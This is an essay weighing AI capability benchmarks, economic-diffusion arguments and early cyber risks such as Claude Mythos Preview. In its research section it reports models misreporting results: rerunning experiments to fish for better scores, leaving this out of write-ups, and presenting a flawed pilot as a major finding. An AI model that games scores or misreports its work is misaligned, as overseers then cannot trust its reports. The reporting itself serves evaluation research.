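A better test of ability is to give AI a whole job and judge the product. The Remote Labor Index, created by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, does this with real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, data analysis and 3D design. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200, according to Scale AI. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's, and count the project as automated if they judge that a paying client would accept the AI's work as at least as good.

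At first, AI failed nearly everything. The best agent, Manus, automated 2.5% of the projects, and GPT-5 managed 1.7%. UNU's *Beyond the Hype*, an article from the United Nations University, used the result to argue that AI agents fail at 97% of real remote work. The score has since risen quickly:

| Model | Share of projects automated |
|---|---|
| Manus, best at launch | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
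| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The scores for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) reports the last three scores, which Anthropic published in November 2026 with the release of Fable 5.2.

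Part of the rise comes from a better setup. For the 2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each model a desktop computer with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticized drafts as a demanding client would. If this setup raises scores, the 2025 models were more capable than the launch figure suggested. But the setup cannot explain most of the change. Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8 with the same kind of tools, though it also had a larger budget because it costs more to run.

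These scores are harder to fake than most. When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times the share that humans accepted. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and untextured. Catching this required opening the file and inspecting the geometry, and the AI judge couldn't use the software well enough to do that reliably.

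A model can be capable of a good deal of paid work before it makes sense for anyone to use it that way. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, and about a sixth of its results were acceptable. If every attempt had used the full budget, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, nearly five times the price of the median project. Actual spending was lower because most attempts did not reach the limit, but somebody would still have had to work out which results were acceptable.

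A success rate also combines tasks a model cannot do with tasks it does inconsistently. Wiblin describes METR's rule of thumb that, on software tasks where a model succeeds half the time, it always completes a third of them, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. Repeated attempts would help only with the tasks it sometimes completes. The Center for AI Safety found that models were no less successful on freelance projects that took people longer. When Fable 5 was the best model tested, models still could not transcribe music or try out a real-time video game, both of which a skilled person does quickly.

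In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) object that such projects are too well defined and self-contained to represent a profession. A freelancer gets a brief and some files, while an employee has to know what colleagues want and what the organization has tried before. Their employer, Epoch AI, has since tested six models on 11 of its own tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

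The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, where 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand over the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) counts 65% as a failure, because a manager would have rejected or revised the work on every one of those tasks if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented this as a major finding about the models. Fable 5.1 studied many examples of Epoch AI's graphics but produced a chart too cluttered to read.

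Hong (2026) tested two newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and neither met the standard for employees. Fable 5.2 can do two fifths of the freelance projects as well as a professional but cannot yet replace Epoch AI's staff on their ordinary tasks. The most likely reason is the one Brand and Burnham gave. Epoch AI's test also changes as models improve. It dropped a task on making basic charts after Fable 5.1 learned to do it acceptably most of the time, so the remaining tasks are, by design, ones that AI does badly.

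### Doing research

The strongest recent evidence of missing abilities comes from testing models on AI research. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported a test in which models had to invent a method of post-training, the stage that shapes a language model's behavior after it has learned from a large body of text. The target was the improvement achieved by Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-invented method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen that method. Each got 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access.

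Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the human method. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. That fell to 15% after the researchers accounted for much slower training and excluded improvements outside the rules, and even this seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement.

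Both models gave a misleading account of their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Fable 5's final write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. A laboratory that used these agents would have to check everything they reported, which would use up much of the time saved.

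The newer models' results are harder to interpret because the training data for both GPT-6 Astra, which got the highest score, and Fable 5.1 probably described the human method. Astra got its result by partly rebuilding that method. Fable 5.1 tried to do the same but gave up after several disappointing experiments. A lack of ideas cannot be the whole problem, because even Fable 5 fell short of the original paper's result when it was given the paper.

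The test sets a high bar, because the models had to match a method that had worked, while human researchers try many that fail. A good researcher with the same budget and no hint might easily have failed too. The result is strong evidence that these models could not reliably invent a successful method on demand, but weaker evidence that they were worse at it than most people in the field.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions with no fixed target. The questions came from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model built for tables of data is given data unlike its training data. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on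 the model, and additional computing for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would any submission.

On the conference's six-point scale, one paper received a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. The agents had begun with hypotheses much like the researchers' own, but abandoned them after small, weak experiments and presented the failures as findings. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent. A reviewing agent rejected every draft, often for the same reasons the human experts later gave, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the research. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

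The agents did much better at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and assembled finished papers. Humans helped with only one technical fault, which was in the software that ran the agents. Before the experiment, nine of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. The rejections surprised the collaborators less, because their median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance.

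Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same failures appeared. Their explanation also fits the Epoch AI results. In both tests, agents gave up on promising work after a few bad experiments, which looks more like poor judgment than an inability to write or run the code.

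The two tests produced different results on honesty. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to misrepresent results, and their agents abandoned attractive claims in favor of dull negative ones. The difference may arise because Epoch AI's models had to beat a numerical score and could raise their own by rerunning an experiment.

The company Prime Intellect reached a related result in August 2026, when it had agents look for ways to train a small language model in fewer steps. No run produced a fundamentally new method, although Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did far better than other models by choosing and combining known methods well. Yet AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem and hundreds of other open problems in mathematics, which suggests that it can have new ideas. A plausible explanation for the difference starts with Wiblin's observation that AI improves fastest where a computer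 can check the answer. A computer can check a proof, but deciding whether a negative result deserves a paper takes judgment, which developers have no comparably easy way to train.

Kapoor and Narayanan, two of the best-known advocates of the slow-diffusion view, both worked on the Kirgis study, which provides some of the best evidence about what AI can do.

### Sorting the evidence

The table brings these tests together with the main business and economic results that skeptics cite.

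| Evidence | What it measures | Models | What it implies about ability in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-zero effect on Danish pay and employment | Economic impact | Chatbots up to 2024 | Nothing |
| 89% of executives see no effect on productivity | Economic impact as managers perceive it | First ChatGPT to GPT-5.2 | Almost nothing |
| Flat profit margins outside the seven largest technology firms | Economic impact | Mixed, up to 2026 | Almost nothing |
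| Acemoglu's estimate of 0.66% over ten years | Forecast of economic impact | AI as researchers judged it in 2023 | Nothing, since ability is one of its inputs |
| 5% of organizations succeed with task-specific tools | The step from pilot to lasting adoption | Up to o3 | Little; many tools of the time could not learn from feedback |
| 25% of American businesses use AI | Adoption | Up to GPT-6 Astra | Nothing |
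| AI did not help novices complete laboratory tasks | Uplift | Models of summer 2025 | Little |
| Experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI (Becker and colleagues) | Uplift | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | Little |
| Programmers took 4% to 18% less time with AI (METR) | Uplift | Coding agents of late 2025 | Little, except that AI probably helps more now |
| Remote Labor Index: 41.3% of projects automated | Capability | Claude Fable 5.2 | AI still fails most of these projects, but many fewer than a year ago |
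| No model meets Epoch AI's standard for employees (Hong) | Capability and reliability | Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra | AI cannot yet do varied office work there without supervision |
| 15% of the gain from a human training method (Owen and Bye) | Capability | GPT-5.6 Sol; Fable 5 did worse | Inventing methods is probably still a weakness; newer models had seen the answer |
| Two research papers rejected (Kirgis and colleagues) | Capability | Claude Opus 4.8, with a check on GPT-5.6 Sol | Judgment in open-ended research was poor in mid-2026 and may still be |

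Nine of the 13 results do not test what a model can do by itself, so in that sense most of the skeptics' evidence concerns deployment and economics. The exact count means little, because leaving out the Danish study or adding another benchmark would change it. It is more useful to ask which results a particular skeptic's argument depends on.

The arguments of Cowen and of Narayanan and Kapoor need only the results on adoption and economic impact, so they would still hold if AI passed all four capability tests. Marcus's argument requires evidence that AI fails at the work itself, which only the capability tests provide.

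Current evidence still supports skepticism about AI's abilities. The best public models of November 2026 failed Hong's test. But this evidence supports a narrower claim than many skeptics made in 2025. Agents were then too unreliable to finish ordinary programming projects, while the remaining failures are mostly in open-ended work, where someone has to decide what is worth doing and when it is good enough. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. He finds its gaps harder to describe than those of earlier models because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts.

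Evidence about ability also goes out of date fastest. A claim that AI cannot do something may stop being true when the next model is released, while the Danish finding will always be true of Denmark in 2024. The claim that AI fails at 97% of freelance projects was accurate in 2025, but a year later the best model failed at 59%. Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat their experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5, and by November 2026 all three had successors.

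Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Wiblin, the best models had by July reached the top of METR's scale for software tasks, because METR could not devise standardized tasks long enough that the models would fail them. As researchers retire the tests that models pass, published failures will increasingly come from the tasks that are hardest for AI. Such failures can still identify real weaknesses, but they are a poor sample of everything a model can do.

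## Does low economic impact show that abilities are missing?

Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI's small economic effects reveal a lot about what it cannot do. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he calls the slow-diffusion explanation for these effects "cope", meaning a comforting excuse. He argues that if models had the abilities employers need, employers would already be paying for them on an enormous scale.

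### The argument from hiring

Patel concludes that AI models are nowhere near as capable as knowledge workers, because companies would spend far more on them if they were. Companies hire people all the time, even though hiring is slow, good candidates are hard to identify, and bad hires are expensive. Patel expects that AI with human-level ability would be much easier to take on. It could read a company's whole message history and all its shared files within minutes, and it could pick up whatever other copies of itself had learned there. An employer who had found one good AI worker could start more copies. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so companies would gladly spend trillions on such a system.

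Patel takes part of this argument from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. Byrnes answers people who expect AI to take decades to spread by pointing out that skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants join an economy at once. They work out where they can be useful and learn whatever else they need, without anyone redesigning the economy for them. Byrnes expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) to do the same.

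In *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, Byrnes (2025) reserves the term AGI for AI that can do on its own what ambitious adults do, such as founding and running a company or learning a new skill. He thought the language models of 2025 would fail badly at this. He also warns against judging AI by GDP, because a cheap technology might transform the world without adding much to GDP if regulation kept other sectors expensive. Byrnes therefore supports Patel's view of how fast AGI would spread, but he does not support using weak growth figures to show that it has not arrived.

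If Patel is right about how employers would behave, low revenue shows that no AI can yet fully replace a knowledge worker. Few people in this debate think one can. Patel repeated his argument to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, and Amodei agreed that current models were not AGI.

Low revenue is much weaker evidence that AI lacks abilities short of those needed to replace a whole worker. A model that can do 60% of an accountant's work is very capable, but a firm cannot simply hire it in place of one. The firm has to find out which 60% the model can do, give the rest to other people, and decide who checks the result. The comparison with immigrants no longer applies, because adoption now involves the usual delays of reorganization.

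### How far short does revenue fall?

Patel wrote in December 2025 that AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude (a factor of about 10,000) too low. The table divides several possible totals for annual pay by the companies' annualized revenue. The revenue figures cover OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI for 2024 and 2025, but only OpenAI and Anthropic for July 2026.

| Annual pay | Pay ÷ revenue, end of 2024 ($6.4 billion) | End of 2025 ($30.4 billion) | July 2026 ($100 billion) |
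|---|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion | 1,600 | 330 | 100 |
| $30 trillion | 4,700 | 990 | 300 |
| $50 trillion | 7,800 | 1,600 | 500 |

When Patel made the claim, the factor was about 1,000, or three orders of magnitude. To get close to 10,000, he would have needed to use revenue from a year earlier and total pay of $50 trillion, the figure he later gave Amodei for the wages of all workers, including those who do not work at a desk.

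The gap has since narrowed quickly. According to Amodei, Anthropic's revenue grew from nothing to about $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9 billion to $10 billion in 2025. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had taken in $17 billion in the third quarter, equivalent to $68 billion a year. Quarterly growth slowed to 47%, from 144% in the second quarter.

Total pay is also the wrong benchmark for AI revenue, because AI companies would charge less than the workers their AI replaced. Wiblin cites an analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, which found that AI completes METR's software tasks for about 3% of what a person would cost. At that price, AI that did $30 trillion worth of work would bring in $900 billion. Actual revenue was about a thirtieth of that $900 billion at the end of 2025 and a ninth by July 2026. The 3% may not hold for other kinds of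 work, and companies would buy more work at such a low price. But Patel himself expects fierce competition between AI developers, which should keep prices well below wages.

A shortage of computer chips limits revenue too. Wiblin reports that the cost of renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, rose 50% between December 2025 and July 2026. Over the previous decade, the price of a given amount of computing had fallen about 30% a year. AI companies must also commit to data centers a year or two in advance. Amodei told Patel that a company would go bankrupt if it bought enough computing for $1 trillion in revenue and earned only $800 billion. Anthropic therefore buys less computing than it might be able to sell, so its revenue could fall short of demand however good its models were.

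Revenue is better evidence of the abilities models have than of those they lack. As Wiblin points out, customers would hardly spend tens of billions of dollars on something useless. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel predicted that by 2030 models would be much better at learning on the job and would start to earn hundreds of billions. OpenAI and Anthropic reached $100 billion in July 2026, the same month Wiblin reported no visible progress on that kind of learning. AI companies can seemingly earn much more without it than Patel expected.

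### Barriers that ability does not remove

Amodei replied to Patel that AI spreads faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast". A programmer can easily set up Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, but at a large company it has to pass legal, security and compliance reviews. Executives who know little about AI have to justify spending perhaps $50 million on the product, and then managers have to plan how 3,000 developers will start using it. He says individual programmers and young startups adopt such tools many months before a large food company does.

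These customers can all buy the same model, so its abilities don't explain why some adopt it later than others. But Amodei has an interest in blaming customers' procedures rather than the product. The delay he describes between early and late adopters is also only months, which is too short to explain most of the gap between AI revenue and wages.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026). He accepts that AI would be cheap to install if people knew what to do with it, but considers this irrelevant because most people do not know. Even expert users miss much of what the models can do. He imagines that developers immediately stop releasing new models. If Patel were right that only missing abilities limit adoption, use should soon level off. Mowshowitz expects that companies given ten years to adapt to the models of February 2026 would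 automate most of the tasks office workers did on a computer at that time.

Legal limits can delay even workers who are clearly capable. An experienced doctor who moves to the United States usually has to pass more exams and often repeats years of training before practicing there. Skilled immigrants join the economy gradually, and the professions that delay them are often the ones that restrict AI.

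Immigrants also have an advantage over AI because they can be held responsible for their work. A doctor can hold a license, sign a report and answer for a mistake in court. When AI makes the same mistake, the hospital or a supervising doctor has to answer for it. A more accurate model would reduce the number of claims, but someone would still have to accept liability for the rest.

Checking AI's work takes time, partly because models make mistakes and partly because employers do not yet trust them. Suppose an expert needs ten hours to write a report and three to check one, and AI can write it almost for free. If the expert has to rewrite one report in five from scratch, each report takes an average of five hours of the expert's time, three for checking and two for rewriting. A flawless model would immediately save the two hours of rewriting. The firm would save the other three only when it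 stopped checking, which might take years of good results.

### Is company knowledge an ability or a barrier?

Every workplace has knowledge that no general training provides. Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist mentioned having to judge whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or merely looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thinks this misses that people are valuable because they can learn such tasks from a few corrections. A laboratory cannot build a training program for every small task, especially when it prepares its slides differently from other laboratories.

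Patel has had the same problem in his own work. His video editors spend months learning what he and his audience like. He told Amodei that language models do "a seven-out-of-ten job" of choosing the best clips from a transcript, and that he can't help them improve as he would an employee.

Amodei replied that a model can learn much of this by reading. A model's working context, the text it can take into account at one time, can hold a million words, which a person would need days or weeks to read. A new programmer may need six months to understand a company's code, while an agent reads it and starts work. Patel objected that code is unusual because it already contains much of what a programmer needs to know, and few other jobs leave such a complete record. Mowshowitz thinks people could create the record. He expects Claude could do most of an editor's job if Patel gave it as much attention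 over six months as he gives a new editor and kept detailed notes on his preferences.

Sometimes a model lacks information because nobody wrote it down or because the company will not grant access, which is a barrier to adoption. At other times the model gets the same files, conversations and corrections as a new employee but improves less, which means it lacks an ability. An employer could tell these problems apart by giving a model everything a new employee gets for six months and comparing their results.

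Nobody seems to have published that experiment, but the available evidence suggests that an ability is missing. Choosing clips from a transcript requires no special access, and Patel says he has spent years trying to build such tools. Fable 5.1's cluttered chart for Epoch AI was a similar failure, since the model had plenty of examples to learn from. Careful notes can make up for part of the weakness, but writing them makes adoption more work, so a missing ability can look like slow diffusion in the statistics.

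Andon Labs, which tests AI in real businesses, has tried something close to Byrnes's test of running a company. It put AI agents in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco, so no cautious manager could block their use. Wiblin reports that the café's agent managed two baristas and found an electricity supplier, but also ordered 120 eggs for a café that couldn't cook them and invented a floor plan for its outdoor seating application. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. The shop's balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent.

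Many cafés opened by people also fail, and newer models might do better than those Wiblin described in July 2026. But the agents paid little attention to long-term strategy, even though no institution prevented them from planning ahead. For work this open-ended, Patel and Byrnes seem to be right that abilities are missing.

### Possible use and actual use

In a study published in March 2026, Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory compared the tasks that AI could in theory speed up with those for which people use Claude. They found that language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but Claude usage covered only 33%. Adoption therefore appeared to be 61 percentage points behind ability.

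The 94% comes from ratings that other researchers, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, published in 2023. A task scored 1 if a language model alone could let a person do it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if that required additional software, and 0 otherwise. The raters judged what should be possible with the models of early 2023, and no one had to show a model doing the task.

Doubling a worker's speed is also far from replacing the worker, who is still involved in every task. A model could therefore score 100% without being the substitute that Patel has in mind. The scale gives the same score to a model that halves a programmer's work and one that does nearly all of it. Models have improved greatly since 2023, but a task that already scored 1 could not score higher.

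The 33% figure understates use. Massenkoff and McCrory counted a task in full if people had automated it with Claude, but only as half if Claude had assisted them. If programmers had used Claude as an assistant for two thirds of their work and automated nothing, the result would have been 33%. The study also leaves out competing products, so a company whose programmers all used ChatGPT would have added nothing to the total.

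Some of the remaining gap clearly comes from barriers to adoption. The 2023 researchers gave their highest rating to authorizing drug refills and sending prescription information to pharmacies. Massenkoff and McCrory agree that a language model could speed this up, but they have not observed Claude doing it. As possible reasons for the gap in general, they list legal constraints, the need for particular software and human checking, as well as the limits of the models. Their data cannot show how much each contributes.

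The study therefore does little to settle the dispute, because its results would look the same whether the models had an ability that went unused or a rater wrongly assumed they had it. A better test would be to measure how use changes when the models improve and little else changes.

### When coding agents improved

Something close to that test took place after Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. Companies had the same lawyers, managers and security rules as in October, but over December tens of thousands of programmers began to report that agents could finally complete substantial projects. According to Wiblin, some posted whole games and apps that Claude had built from a single short prompt in 10 or 20 hours of independent work.

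If the cause was fewer failures at each step, as Wiblin thinks, even a small improvement could have had a large effect. Suppose a project has 100 steps and one uncorrected error ruins it:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing all 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 98% | 13% |
| 99.5% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

A programmer would do better to write the code by hand if the model is 98% reliable at each step, but handing over the project starts to make sense at 99.5%, an improvement of only 1.5 percentage points.

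There is no published count of the tasks programmers gave to agents before and after the change. The evidence is mainly programmers' own reports, supported by the rise in chip rents and Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $10 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May 2026. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, since revenue had already been growing tenfold each year, and enthusiasm on social media probably added to it. Still, use seems to have grown within months of a better model's release, as one would expect from Patel's argument. In programming, poor reliability had been a bigger obstacle than slow institutions.

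However, programming may have been unusually ready for better models. Programmers already had Claude Code and could install it themselves, the code contained much of the information an agent needed, and running a program often shows whether it works. A hospital or an insurer would have to change more before it could use an equally good model. The share of American businesses using AI rose only from 18% in December 2025 to 25% in late October 2026, so the change in programming did not spread quickly to the rest of the economy.

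Better agents did not immediately produce large overall gains, even for programmers. Patel asked Amodei why nobody could see a renaissance in software if the tools were so useful. Amodei estimated in February 2026 that coding models made Anthropic's work 15% to 20% faster in total, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. Mowshowitz finds such a small figure hard to believe and puts his own speedup at over 500%. Both estimates could be roughly right, because a person can write code many times faster while the rest of a company's work takes as long as before.

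### How much should flat productivity change someone's mind?

The evidence from programming suggests that missing abilities can explain low use, while the evidence from medicine shows that other barriers can. To judge what low economic impact implies about AI in general, it helps to put numbers on both possibilities. The likelihood ratio compares how probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false:

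likelihood ratio = probability of flat productivity if models have broad ability ÷ probability of flat productivity if they lack it

Here, broad ability means that a model with suitable tools can do most knowledge work as well as a typical employee. Flat productivity means that economists see no rise they can attribute to AI. A ratio of 1 would not be evidence either way, and the closer the ratio is to zero, the stronger the evidence against broad ability.

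All the probabilities in this table are invented. They describe someone who starts out 50% confident that a newly released model has broad ability.

| Time since the model's release | Chance of flat productivity if it has broad ability | Chance if it lacks it | Likelihood ratio | Confidence afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 90% | 97% | 0.93 | 48% |
| 3 years | 65% | 94% | 0.69 | 41% |
| 5 years | 35% | 90% | 0.39 | 28% |
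| 10 years | 8% | 80% | 0.10 | 9% |

For the first result, 50% confidence is odds of 1 to 1. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio gives odds of 0.93 to 1, which is 0.93 ÷ 1.93, or 48%. Each row starts again from 50% because ten flat years include the first five, so multiplying the ratios together would count the early years more than once.

After one year, flat productivity is likely whether or not AI has broad ability. Even if it does, firms would still be reviewing contracts and reorganizing, developers would be short of chips, and a large effect could take about two years to stand out from noise in the national figures. After ten years, these explanations are much less convincing. If AI lacks broad ability, flat productivity also becomes slightly less likely over time, since a less capable model might still raise productivity.

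The years count from each model's release. Productivity data since 2022 are reasonable evidence that the first ChatGPT could not do most knowledge work, but hardly anyone believes it could. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November 2026, so even the first row does not apply to them yet.

Patel would reject the 90% in the first row. If firms could adopt capable AI more easily than they hire people, productivity would probably rise within a year. If the chance of its staying flat were only 30%, the likelihood ratio would be 0.31, and a single flat year would reduce confidence from 50% to 24%. Amodei would choose a number higher than 30%, since he told Patel that trillions in revenue might follow a year or two after extremely capable models, or conceivably five.

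The rapid adoption of coding agents is a reason to move somewhat toward Patel's number. But national productivity also depends on hospitals, schools, government offices and many other employers that cannot change as fast as a programmer can install a tool. For the whole economy, something closer to 90% seems more realistic.

Direct tests can provide strong evidence much sooner. Epoch AI found within weeks that neither Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra met its standard for employees. If a model with broad ability had a 10% chance of failing that test, and a model without broad ability had a 95% chance, the likelihood ratio would be 0.11. These numbers are also invented, but they would make one failed test about as strong as evidence as ten years of flat productivity.

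## Can a capability be dangerous before it is widely used?

Low adoption protects people from some of AI's harms but not from others. Diagnostic software can harm only the patients of hospitals that have installed it, and AI can replace workers only where employers use it, so these harms grow with the number of users. But a criminal who uses AI to break into a company's computers doesn't need anybody else to adopt it. Some harms can occur before a model has any customers, while its developer is testing it or using it for research.

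| Source of the harm | Examples | Does slow adoption reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread use | Job losses, errors in medical software | Yes, roughly in proportion |
| One capable user | A cyberattack, a biological weapon | Only if it keeps the model away from that user |
| The developer's own use or testing | A model under test breaks into another company's systems | No |

For an attack by one person, the number of people with access to the model matters more than the share of the economy that uses it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance of using the model for a serious attack in a given year. With *n* such people, the chance of at least one attack is:

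chance of an attack = 1 − 0.9999ⁿ

That gives 9.5% for 1,000 people, 63% for 10,000 and almost 100% for 100,000. 100,000 people are only about 0.06% of the American labor force, far too few to notice in a survey of AI adoption. A developer can greatly reduce this risk by giving a model to only 1,000 people, especially if it chooses them carefully, but slow adoption by hospitals and banks does not reduce it.

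### Why slow diffusion might protect people

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that risks arise when people deploy AI, so individuals, companies and governments have many chances to intervene after a model gains a new ability and before any harm occurs. They therefore worry less about how quickly developers improve the models.

In the original 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, its ability to change its environment. A system capable of running an electricity grid cannot run one until an operator connects it, and they expect operators to be cautious. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, they argue, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important.

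Organizations seem cautious where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor earlier listed about 50 uses of statistical models to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child abuse. Most relied on decades-old techniques, partly because newer models are harder to check. For example, Epic's tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in the internal tests it was flagging cases that doctors were already treating. Regulators such as the FDA further slow the use of such tools.

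The essay also argues that AI helps defenders. The owner of a program can use AI to find and fix its flaws before an attacker finds them. Google, for instance, has added language models to its fuzzing tools, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer defenses of this kind to training models to refuse harmful requests. Email filters and secure browsers work no matter who wrote a message, while a model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether it is for marketing or fraud.

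People who cite slow adoption as reassurance about hacking go further than Narayanan and Kapoor do. The journalist Derek Thompson had accepted their view of jobs but worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that only their argument about jobs depends on slow adoption. They acknowledge that an attacker can skip the slow process by which organizations adopt AI. Their argument about misuse depends instead on the offense-defense balance, meaning whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability.

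Narayanan and Kapoor are fairly optimistic about that balance. Automated tools have been better than people at finding software flaws for years. Although anyone could download them, they became mainly a tool for defenders, who know their own systems better than attackers do. But Narayanan and Kapoor concede that earlier changes of this kind were painful, and that 15-year-olds could at one point take down leading shopping sites and search engines. They don't expect the change to AI to be smooth by default either.

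### Attackers and developers do not wait

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens allows that Narayanan and Kapoor might be completely right about diffusion, but argues that slow adoption by institutions is evidence about the institutions, not the technology. A hospital may need years to approve a new diagnostic tool, but a criminal can use AI without anyone's approval.

Attackers can also tolerate unreliable tools. An AI system that correctly prepares only one tax return in ten is useless to an accountant. But a criminal whose AI system breaks into one company in ten can try 50 companies and expect about five successes, with a 99.5% chance of at least one. Failed attempts may alert the targets, but the criminal doesn't have to compensate anyone for them. Poor reliability, which greatly slows adoption by businesses, is therefore much less of an obstacle to crime.

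The internet security engineer Eric Rescorla (2026) concludes that existing models are capable enough to help attackers, and that nobody can realistically stop sophisticated users from misusing them. Even the skeptic Gary Marcus points out in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* that AI can cause harm without being AGI, so people can share this worry without having a high opinion of the models' abilities.

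Developers have even less reason to wait, because they can run a new model as soon as they have trained it, without a sales contract, a regulator's approval or a customer's security review. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly, but the concern about developers holds even if it does spread slowly. Three cases from 2026 involve models that had few or no users outside their developer.

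### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access only to selected organizations so they could secure their own software, through a program called Project Glasswing that included up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

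Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and distinguishes between two abilities an attacker needs, finding a flaw and exploiting it. Exploiting a flaw might mean working out an input that lets the attacker run commands on someone else's computer.

Mythos Preview was a clear advance in exploiting software flaws. Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some skeptics had seen little difference between the two models, partly because they relied on results from an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on several tests.

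The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Among 21 organizations that used Mythos Preview, publicly recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But these organizations were also spending far more on the search, so older models might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantages in finding flaws were that it raised fewer false alarms overall and was better at identifying which flaws mattered, both of which save people a good deal of time.

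Tests by the British government provide similar evidence. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of these simulations in full, succeeding in three of ten attempts. But the institute could not determine whether it could do the same against well-defended systems, as Tom Quinn of the technology site DIGIT notes.

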